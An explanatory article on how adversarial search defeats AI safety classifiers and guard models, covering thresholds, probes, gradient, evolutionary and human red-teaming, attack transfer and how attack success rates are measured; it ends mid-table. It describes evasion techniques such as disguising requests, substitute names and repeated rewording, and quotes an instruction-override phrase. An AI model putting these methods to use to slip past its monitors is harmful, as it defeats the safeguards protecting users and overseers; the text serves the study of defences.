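# Jailbreak optimisation against safety classifiers: how adversarial search raises attack success rates on guardrail models

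## What is a safety classifier, and when has it failed?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a model that labels an AI system's inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful so that the system can block the harmful ones. The classifier protects the guarded model, which is the AI model that answers the user. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs built to obtain content the system should withhold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore all run classifiers alongside their models as a further defence.

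These classifiers often look close to perfect on fixed collections of known attacks. They do much worse against an attacker who searches by trying an input, checking the classifier's response, changing the input and trying again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such searches against twelve published defences, four of them classifiers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

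### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier reads the prompt before the guarded model does, and if it blocks the prompt, the guarded model never runs. An output classifier reads the answer. Chatbots show their answers piece by piece, so an output classifier that waits for the full answer either delays the user or lets harmful text through in the meantime. For this reason, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents two versions of Alibaba's guard model, one that judges finished text and one that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as the guarded model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that also works token by token. It estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set limit.

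Classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately miss some attacks. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long innocent text, or have the guarded model answer in substitute names, so that an answer about a dangerous chemical reads like one about food flavourings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that both tricks worked against Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. They moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt and so has the text that explains the substitute names.

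Many products check only part of a conversation at a time. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, its commercial filter checks each prompt and each response separately and doesn't track the conversation, so it treats a request spread over five messages as five unrelated messages. It also doesn't decode encoded text.

### What a classifier is made of

The kind of safety classifier that needs the least computing power is a small text detector. Developers take a compact language model of the BERT family and train it on examples of known attacks and harmless text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is typical. According to its model card, it has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), reads up to 512 tokens at a time, assigns one of two labels, and takes about a tenth of a second per check.

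A larger kind uses a full language model as the guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to create *Llama Guard*. The guard receives a written list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's. Its first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives that token serves as a score. Meta's staff labelled only about 14,000 prompts and responses. Two years later, the Qwen Team used 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard and added a third label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ.

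OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that takes the developer's policy as input at the time of use and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. According to OpenAI, a conventional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. The reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. OpenAI itself first uses small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review.

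Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are proprietary services that take a customer's text and return a verdict. Neither customers nor outside researchers can inspect the underlying models.

A probe is a small classifier that works without a separate model to read the text. Its input is the guarded model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token it processes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a system that acts against a prompt if σ(f(X) + b) > τ. Here X holds the activations from one middle layer of the guarded model, f is the small trained function, b is a constant, σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The guarded model computes X anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. On requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes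 at Google DeepMind performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google uses probes of this type in its public Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues add that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most of these classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks a message. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful traffic that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful traffic that it catches.

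Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, give figures that show the trade. They built a probe for Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI, and tested it on 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless requests about computer security. They had fixed two thresholds beforehand on other data. Turned back into counts, their percentages look like this:

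| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 676 | 787 |
| Harmful requests missed | 324 | 213 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 15 | 43 |
| Harmless requests passed | 735 | 707 |
| Miss rate | 32.4% | 21.3% |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The probe is the same in both columns. Lowering the threshold catches 111 more harmful requests and blocks 28 more harmless ones.

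Live traffic is overwhelmingly harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a million requests contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones, and a false positive rate of 5.7% would block some 57,000 harmless requests in order to stop 787 harmful ones. The calculation overstates the problem for this probe, because the 750 harmless requests come from a test designed to provoke false refusals. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the lower setting flagged only 0.56%. Developers still keep the rate very low. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. An attacker's request only has to score below the threshold, so raising the threshold to avoid refusing ordinary users also makes attacks easier.

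Summary statistics can hide large differences in how many attacks a classifier catches. A common one is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Meta's own benchmark, the first Prompt Guard and its successor had similar AUCs, 0.987 and 0.998. But with thresholds set so that each model blocked 1% of harmless prompts, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

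The right threshold also depends on who labelled the test. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The Qwen Team reports F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct on a scale from 0 to 100. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another set, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two sets had different standards for what counts as unsafe, so a benchmark score partly measures agreement with its labellers.

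### Harmful content and hijacked instructions

The word "guardrail" is used for two different kinds of detector, and published figures often mix them. A harm detector looks for dangerous subject matter, while an injection detector looks for text meant to take control of the model. The typical case is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page to turn the AI system that reads it against its own user.

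Meta's Prompt Guard flags attempts to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful", according to its model card. Its task therefore includes catching a demand to ignore all previous instructions and write a limerick, but not a plainly worded question about making a nerve agent. A harm detector should do the opposite. An injection doesn't have to mention anything dangerous. Nasr and colleagues found one that was an ordinary note saying office policy required a file to be deleted.

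Vendors group the detection of jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmful content in different ways. Microsoft separates attacks typed by the user from attacks hidden in documents, and also scans the output of software tools for hidden attacks. Google uses a single filter for prompt injections and jailbreaks, and other filters for hate speech or dangerous content. Qwen3Guard lists "jailbreak" as one of nine categories of harm and applies it only to inputs.

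A classifier's detection rate can differ greatly between jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that, before any attempt at evasion, Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected 89.74% of the jailbreaks in the test set but only 58.92% of the prompt injections, so an average would not describe its performance on either. The four classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated, discussed at the start of this section, faced prompt injections. Those success rates are therefore evidence about how classifiers behave under adversarial search, but only indirect evidence about how easily someone could get weapons instructions past a harm detector.

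### The two conditions of a full jailbreak

Someone who wants forbidden information needs a full jailbreak, in which a single prompt gets the guarded model to give a useful harmful answer and the classifier to allow the exchange.

Many studies measure only attacks on the guard or only attacks on the language model. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines success for both. An attack on a guard succeeds if the guard labels a disguised prompt safe and the prompt still carries the original harmful intent. The second condition excludes requests rewritten until they are harmless, which the guard would be right to pass. An attack on a language model succeeds if the answer fulfils the harmful request. For each request and each target, Qi and colleagues count the best attack available.

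Success rates measured separately against the classifier and the guarded model do not combine into a rate for the whole system. For example, one attack on a request may get past the classifier but be refused by the model, while another gets a full answer from the model that the classifier blocks. The tests would count one success against each, even though nothing harmful reached the user. The share of requests for which a single prompt defeats both cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, and may be far below it.

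Disguises that confuse a classifier tend to confuse the guarded model too. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and garbled the answer. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Answers this unreliable are of little use to a would-be weapon maker who cannot check the chemistry. But Cunningham and colleagues take the large gap between the two results as a warning that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less. Sharma and colleagues account for lost quality in their scoring by counting an answer only if it has at least half the detail that the model would give without safeguards.

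Bypassing the classifier alone is therefore a weaker result than a full jailbreak, but it still matters when the guarded model refuses little by itself. The classifier is then most of the protection, and a prompt that passes it will usually get an answer. A classifier can also fail to protect because of how it is configured. Microsoft and Google both let customers run their filters in a mode that records detections without blocking anything, so harmful content gets through even when the classifier detects it.

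### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks made without regard to the defence being tested. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence and adjusted using feedback from it. Nasr and colleagues argue that only tests with adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness, since a real attacker can use whatever works. This point dates back at least to the 2010s, when image recognition researchers repeatedly broke published defences against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

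A static test can still be hard if its attacks are new. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones, most of which disguised a harmful request in professional language. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote its prompts with attacks that might work in mind. Some of its labels are also debatable. In one example, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the vendor database, which not every policy would forbid. But the margin of error can't explain a gap of 57 points, and the gap appeared without any adversarial search, since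 Young ran each prompt through each guard only once.

Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it is tested against. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, adapts to its target. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on recordings of Shade's successful attacks on Beam, and the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But Shade had adapted to Beam and had received no feedback from the probe, so this was a static test of the probe, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. Even in this static test, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours.

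## How can a search find harmful inputs that a classifier passes?

Finding a full jailbreak is a search problem with several conditions. Write r for the harmful request, x for a candidate prompt, s(x) for the classifier's score and τ for its threshold. Let u(r, x) be how useful the guarded model's answer to x would be to someone who wanted r. The attacker's problem is then:

find x in K(r) such that s(x) < τ and u(r, x) ≥ m

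Here K(r) is the set of prompts that keep the request intact, and m is the least usefulness the attacker will accept. If the system has an output classifier, the answer's score must also stay below a threshold.

The search is a constrained optimisation problem in which the attacker lowers the classifier's score while still meeting the other conditions. This approach predates chatbots. The US standards institute NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning traces early cases to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that label inputs malicious or benign, using a search that minimised the classifier's own scoring function.

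The score is the easiest part to compute. For images, researchers replaced K(r) with the simple rule that no pixel may change by more than a small amount, so that the picture looks the same to a person. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks have no comparable rule, because any text counts if it produces harmful content. Usefulness is no easier to define. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe an attack as a formal game in which a test determines whether the system's result was helpful and harmless, and state that nobody can write that test as a program. Automated attackers therefore rely on a stand-in, often another language model that grades the answers. A search guided by a poor stand-in is wasted. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking program raised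 its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited a quirk of language models and gave no evidence about the defence.

An attacker needs only one prompt that works, so trying many prompts can defeat a classifier even if it rarely misses. Suppose a classifier catches 99.9% of the possible rewordings of a request. Someone who tries 1,000 rewordings at random has a 63% chance that at least one passes, and with 3,000 the chance is 95%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and ignores whether the guarded model then answers. A search uses each result to choose the next attempt, so it may need fewer attempts than random guessing.

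### Why such inputs exist

A classifier learns from a finite set of examples, and some harmful inputs are unlike any of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that let through undisguised requests for coaching on how to gamble, because its training data had no such category. Young suspects that Qwen3Guard did poorly on new prompts for a related reason, which is that its training data included the public prompts.

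Even where the training data covers a subject, the classifier may have learned superficial features instead of what makes a prompt harmful, because training rewards any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists the datasets used to train and test detectors of malicious prompts, and several contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. All 520 entries in AdvBench and all 400 in HarmBench are malicious, while all 1,000 in SoftAge are harmless. A classifier trained on such a mixture can score well by recognising the style of each collection.

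The errors of working guard models fit this explanation. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports false alarms on prompts that used phrases such as "burn it down" figuratively. If alarming words can get a harmless prompt blocked, leaving them out can presumably help a harmful request pass.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests this more directly by rewording texts without changing their meaning and checking whether the verdict changes. It covers six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. The verdict flipped less than 1% of the time for texts that a model had confidently rated safe, but between 36% and 75% of the time, depending on the model, for texts it had confidently rated unsafe. Several of the higher figures are round (50%, 60%, 75%), which suggests that few texts were confidently rated unsafe, so the exact values deserve little weight. The direction matters more,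 because an attacker wants to flip verdicts from unsafe to safe, and these were ordinary paraphrases that nobody had selected to evade a classifier.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls a jailbreak "a failure of invariance" because changing the form of the prompt changes the model's behaviour even though the harmful intent stays the same. NIST gives an extreme case, in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word appeared as a picture made of typed characters, which left the meaning of the request unchanged.

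That picture is also unlike anything in the safety training. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows earlier work in calling this mismatched generalisation. A language model learns to read many languages and encodings from its general training data, but as Villa and colleagues explain, its safety training often covers only a few common languages in ordinary text. A separate classifier can make the mismatch worse if it is much smaller than the guarded model, because it may be unable to read text that the guarded model understands.

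The other standard explanation for jailbreaks is competing objectives, where a prompt brings the model's training to follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. This explanation mostly applies to the guarded model, but a guard built from a language model can have the same weakness. Young found two guard models that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

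Some inputs pass without exploiting a blind spot. Many of the successful prompt injections that Nasr and colleagues collected looked as ordinary as the note about office policy. The detectors couldn't have flagged them out of context without blocking far more harmless text. Better training on strange inputs would not help there, because the harmful and harmless texts look alike.

### Can a classifier have no such inputs?

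In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a finite set of axioms cannot settle every question in mathematics. Adding a rule to close one gap leaves others. The proof shows that a successful prompt exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and Vassilev advises making the search require more resources than attackers have.

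In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show how an input classifier can fail because it has less computing time than the model it guards. They use time-lock puzzles, cryptographic puzzles that hide a message so that anyone can produce the puzzle quickly but nobody can open it without a long computation. An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. A guarded model with enough computing time would solve it and follow the instruction, while a much faster input classifier couldn't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. They prove that, if time-lock puzzles are secure, there are language models for which every fast input classifier fails in this way.

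Ball and colleagues concede that the language model in the proof is artificial and built for the purpose. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. That is a fair warning against promising perfect protection, but weak evidence about the models now in use. The theorem also assumes a classifier with no access to the guarded model's internals, so it doesn't cover probes. Neither proof shows how long a search would take against a real classifier. That time depends heavily on what the attacker can see.

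### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the score would change with a small change to each part of the input, so one calculation gives information about every position in the prompt. This access is realistic for guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which anyone can download. For a proprietary classifier, white-box tests mainly show the worst case.

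With score access, the attacker sends a prompt and gets back the classifier's score. Each query gives much less information than gradient access would, but the attacker can still compare two blocked prompts and continue from the one with the lower score. In image attacks, a program can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the image and recording how each one affects the score.

An attacker who sees only the classifier's verdict can't tell which blocked attempts came close to passing. Nasr and colleagues say that a plain success-or-failure signal essentially makes the search random.

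A combination lock shows how much partial feedback can shorten a search. Suppose a lock has six dials of ten digits each. A thief would need at most 60 tries if each dial clicked at its correct digit, but up to a million if the only feedback was whether the lock opened. The lock has only one correct combination, but a great many wordings may get past a classifier, so a search can succeed even without partial feedback.

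Attackers can also make each query more informative. Image attacks can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move along the boundary between the two labels towards the picture the attacker wants. According to NIST, recent attacks on image classifiers without inside access typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With text, the attacker can use other information the system reveals. Nasr and colleagues had a language model read the target system's responses and grade each attempt from 1 to 10, which gave the search a score to improve. Against the four injection detectors, they also supplied the detector's confidence score, so those results assume more access than many attackers would have.

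An attacker who can't query the target freely may use a substitute, another model that behaves similarly. The attacker searches the substitute with full access, then tries the results on the target. NIST describes researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection by training an imitation of it and applying what they learned. This approach requires few suspicious attempts on the target, but the attack may not transfer.

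### Four families of search

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as the same loop, which proposes candidates, scores them, selects the promising ones, and updates the method for the next round. Their four families of attack differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

Gradient-based methods use white-box access to work out which changes to the text should help. This line of work began with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG searches for a suffix, a short run of tokens to attach to a request, by using gradients to pick out promising token replacements and keeping those that work best. Researchers have since published more than 30 methods that build on GCG. *TROPT* (2026) brings such methods together in one framework that covers language models, embedding models and classifiers. The AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised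 search algorithms that outperform the existing ones.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks, and training updates its weights according to how well they work. Unlike a fixed attack program, the model gets better at attacking a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues saw this clearly with Data Sentinel, which checks for injected instructions by testing whether a model can still carry out a secret task. Almost all the early attacks failed, but the attacker improved rapidly once it found a few that partly worked. It improved more gradually against other defences.

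Evolutionary search improves a pool of candidate texts without changing the attacking model's weights. In each round, a program picks some earlier attempts, gives them to a language model with their results, and asks for better versions. Nasr and colleagues used a program that also keeps different kinds of candidates, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest. They also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the exact choice matters much. Most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of the 800-query limit.

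The last family is human red-teaming, in which people write an attack, see the result and revise it. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the target system's reasoning and its use of software tools, but nobody told them which defences might be running.

Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence, so their study can't be used to rank the four families in general. They tested the injection detectors with evolutionary search and human attackers, and used the gradient method on only one of the twelve defences, a protective prompt.

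### Why text is harder to search than images

Programs have long been better than people at attacking image classifiers, because images are almost ideal for gradient-based search. The search can make each pixel very slightly lighter or darker, and thousands of these changes together can change the classifier's label without visibly changing the image.

An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, the way they could lighten a pixel, because there is no token halfway between "open" and "close". A gradient may indicate a useful change to the numbers that represent a token in the model, but the attacker then has to replace the result with an actual token, and the nearest one may have a quite different effect. Changing a single word can also cause a large and unexpected change in the model's behaviour. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting methods as extremely inefficient and close to random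 search.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token sequence has 10^100 possible versions. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG sends its target about 256,000 queries to optimise one short suffix. Their evolutionary search used at most 800 per scenario, partly because it uses a language model to propose fluent, plausible text and so never tries most of those combinations.

An attack on a text classifier must also preserve the meaning of the request, which is harder than preserving what an image shows. Two images with similar pixel values nearly always show the same thing, so an attack program can simply limit how much the pixels change. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) explains that this fails for text because two sentences can have the same meaning but very different numerical features. A program that changes those features only slightly may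 produce numbers that correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence that no longer makes the request.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared their evolutionary search directly with the competition's human contestants on 29 prompt-injection scenarios, each pairing a defence with a particular language model. The contestants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% within its 800 queries.

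The totals exaggerate the difference between one person and the search program. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and up to several hundred people worked on each, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, which beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would raise the program's rate, because its results varied considerably between runs. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write its candidates, and a stronger model might well do better.

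A defence that survives automated search may still fail against a large group of determined people, plausibly because some effective attacks are hard to automate. Rando and colleagues note that many good attacks on language models depend on role-play, building up a long conversation or con artists' techniques. People know how to do these things, but they are hard to express as a quantity for a program to maximise. Gradient-based optimisation tends to produce gibberish instead.

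Attackers outside the laboratory may not need optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages built to steal passwords). The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector was uncertain about. Attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

### Why one attack works on many requests

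An attacker often doesn't have to repeat the search for every request, and a simplified classifier shows why. Suppose the classifier turns a prompt x into a list of features φ(x), multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant b. It blocks the prompt if the total, w·φ(x) + b, is above a cut-off. Now suppose that some disguise changes the features by the same amount δ whatever the request, so that it changes every total by w·δ. If w·δ is −3, the disguise works for the request that the attacker used to develop it and for every other request whose total was less than 3 above the cut-off.

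Real classifiers are complicated, and no disguise affects every request equally, so a disguise that works on one request transfers only partially to others. How well it transfers also depends on what the attack exploits. Making a request look like routine office work may work for many subjects, but a substitute for the name of one chemical will not.

NIST describes an attack on image classifiers that tunes a single faint pattern on a sample of images until adding the pattern to most other images makes a classifier mislabel them. Such patterns also work across networks with different designs, which suggests that networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries.

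Transfer from one language model to another is less reliable. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied it with 10,329 jailbreak prompts and 20 open models, none of them a dedicated safety classifier. The paper measured how similar two models are by checking whether both placed the same prompts, from a set of 10,000 harmless ones, close together in their internal representations. Jailbreaks that worked strongly on one model were more likely to work on another, especially a similar one. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, though some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

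A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and attacks developed on the imitation became more successful against the original. Because the training used none of the original's responses to harmful requests, a company can't prevent this copying just by having its model refuse such requests. The experiment doesn't show whether the method works as well on a classifier, which returns a verdict instead of a page of text. An attacker may already have access to a similar model, though, because developers often build guard models from openly available language models, as Meta did with Llama Guard.

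An attack has to be in the text itself to carry over to other models, because each model represents the same text with different internal numbers. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports experiments that optimised a model's internal numbers directly, without requiring them to correspond to real words. The resulting attacks could work on the model they were made for, but they failed on other models, even those whose internal lists of numbers had the same length.

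## How should an attack success rate be read?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets on which an attack succeeds. It depends on which targets the testers count, how many attempts they allow for each target and what they accept as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight published attacks on three small open language models and graded the answers in several ways. An attack that translates requests into less widely used languages had an ASR of 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers on how specific and convincing they were.

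Most research on measuring ASR concerns language models that have no separate classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on classifiers.

### What the percentage counts

In most studies, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, and a language-model grader found at least one success for 25 of the requests. The ASR is therefore 50%, but as few as 25 of the 5,000 answers could have been successes. A reader who took 50% as the chance that the next attempt works could overestimate that chance by a factor of 100.

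That experiment used undisguised requests. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same requests only once each, the grader found no successes. Much of the ASR of an attack that gets 100 attempts may therefore come from repetition, so a fair comparison also gives the undisguised request 100 attempts.

Some models also answer harmful requests without any attack. Another of the three models, Vicuna, gave successful answers to 24% of the plain requests on the first try. An attack that wraps requests in a fictional story scored 32%, only eight percentage points higher. For a classifier, the equivalent baseline is the share of undisguised harmful requests that it misses.

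### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the other attempts. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, this gives 63% for 100 attempts. The attack is no better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

The formula holds for a single request, and real requests differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 2% for half the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but the ASR grows quite differently:

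| Attempts per request | ASR if p is 1% for every request | ASR if p is 2% for half and 0% for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 49.9% |

The ASR in the last column cannot exceed 50%. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish the two cases, and a test with ten barely can. A long run of failures also doesn't show that a request is safe, since 100 attempts at a request with p = 1% have a 37% chance of all failing.

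Researchers who store the result of every attempt can work out how well the attack would have done with fewer attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) calculates the average number of attempts needed to reach the first success. If h of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, and the attacker made them in random order, this average is (M + 1)/(h + 1). With four successes in 100 attempts, it is about 20. The paper reports the median of these averages over the requests on which the attack succeeded at least once. This median can be low even if the attack never succeeded on most requests, so it should be reported with the ASR.

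*Depth, Not Breadth* also warns that attempts must genuinely differ. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked prompt gains nothing. Against such a classifier, k should count different prompts.

### Why the curves look like power laws

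Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated attempts on the leading models of the time. Their program made random changes to a request's spelling and capitalisation, sent it, and repeated this until a grader flagged an answer as harmful or the budget ran out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 plain requests on a single try. With altered requests, the ASR was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, only about 20% of the answers were harmful.

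For most models, the ASR after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final ASR, after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that ended with the highest ASRs.

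The power law was puzzling because (1 − p)^k shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that each request individually followed the exponential formula. The average followed a power law because p varied so much between requests. Attacks on easy requests succeed early, so the requests that remain are increasingly hard.

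If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If p were 50% for every request, which gives the same average p, only 0.1% would be unbroken after ten. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the number of very hard requests itself follows a power law as p approaches zero. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its ASR rose faster than a power law because it had no such tail of very hard requests, and the attack broke every request within the budget.

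Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a true power law. In tests on five open models, the exponent b drifted as the number of attempts grew. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli argues that this may come from the limited size of the test sets, because once only the few hardest requests remain, their exponential curves dominate. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do, although a check with altered characters supported the same mathematical model. The dispute matters little for forecasts slightly beyond the tested number of attempts, but it matters a great deal at thousands of times that number.

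### When each attempt builds on the last

A directed search, which uses earlier results to guide later attempts, can raise p, while random changes leave it unchanged. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) compares the two for an attacker with only ten mediocre jailbreaks. Algorithms that learned from feedback which jailbreak to use reached an ASR of about 50%, averaged over 15 models, compared with about 20% for choosing without feedback.

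A better starting prompt also raises p. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with an existing attack that fills the prompt with examples of an AI complying. This reduced the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

The formula for independent attempts can also overestimate the ASR of a directed search, because a search can get stuck. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack on Vicuna that repeatedly rewords a request. Its ASR was 64% with five separate searches per request and 16% with one. They also allowed the fictional-story attack five answers per request instead of one, and its ASR rose from 32% to 66%. These changes reversed the ranking of the two attacks, from 64% against 32% to 16% against 66%, although neither method had changed. The single search also produced fewer answers in total, so its lower ASR could be due to fewer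 fresh starts, fewer attempts, or both. A report on a directed search should therefore give the number of separate runs as well as their length.

A report of an attack success rate (ASR) should also state whether the attacker ran a new search for each request. If each search takes 800 queries, attacking 100 requests takes 80,000. Another attacker might spend 5,000 queries tuning one disguise on a few practice requests, then try it once on each of 100 new ones. If it works on 60 of them, the ASR on held-out requests (those not used for tuning) is 60%, for a total of 5,100 queries. The first attacker may report a higher ASR, but the second attacker's disguise is far more useful because it can be reused on new requests. A high ASR on the practice requests alone wouldn't show this. A jailbreak that succeeds on held-out requests is called universal, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, has put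 a dollar cost on finding one.

### Counting computation instead of attempts

Attempts can differ enormously in how much computation they take. Each step of the gradient-based attack GCG tests many possible changes to the prompt, while an attack that pastes the request into a known template needs only one answer from the target. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare such attacks by counting the arithmetic operations they require. For each limit on the number of steps, they plot the average computation used per request against the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. From this risk-compute curve, they read the computation needed to succeed on half the requests, which they set to infinity if the attack never reaches half. They also calculate an average efficiency, the risk gained per unit of computation.

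They tested language models of up to eight billion parameters with at most ten steps per request. Some of their results on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, were:

| Model | Attack | ASR after ten steps | Trillion operations to break half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | GCG | 99% | 20.0 |
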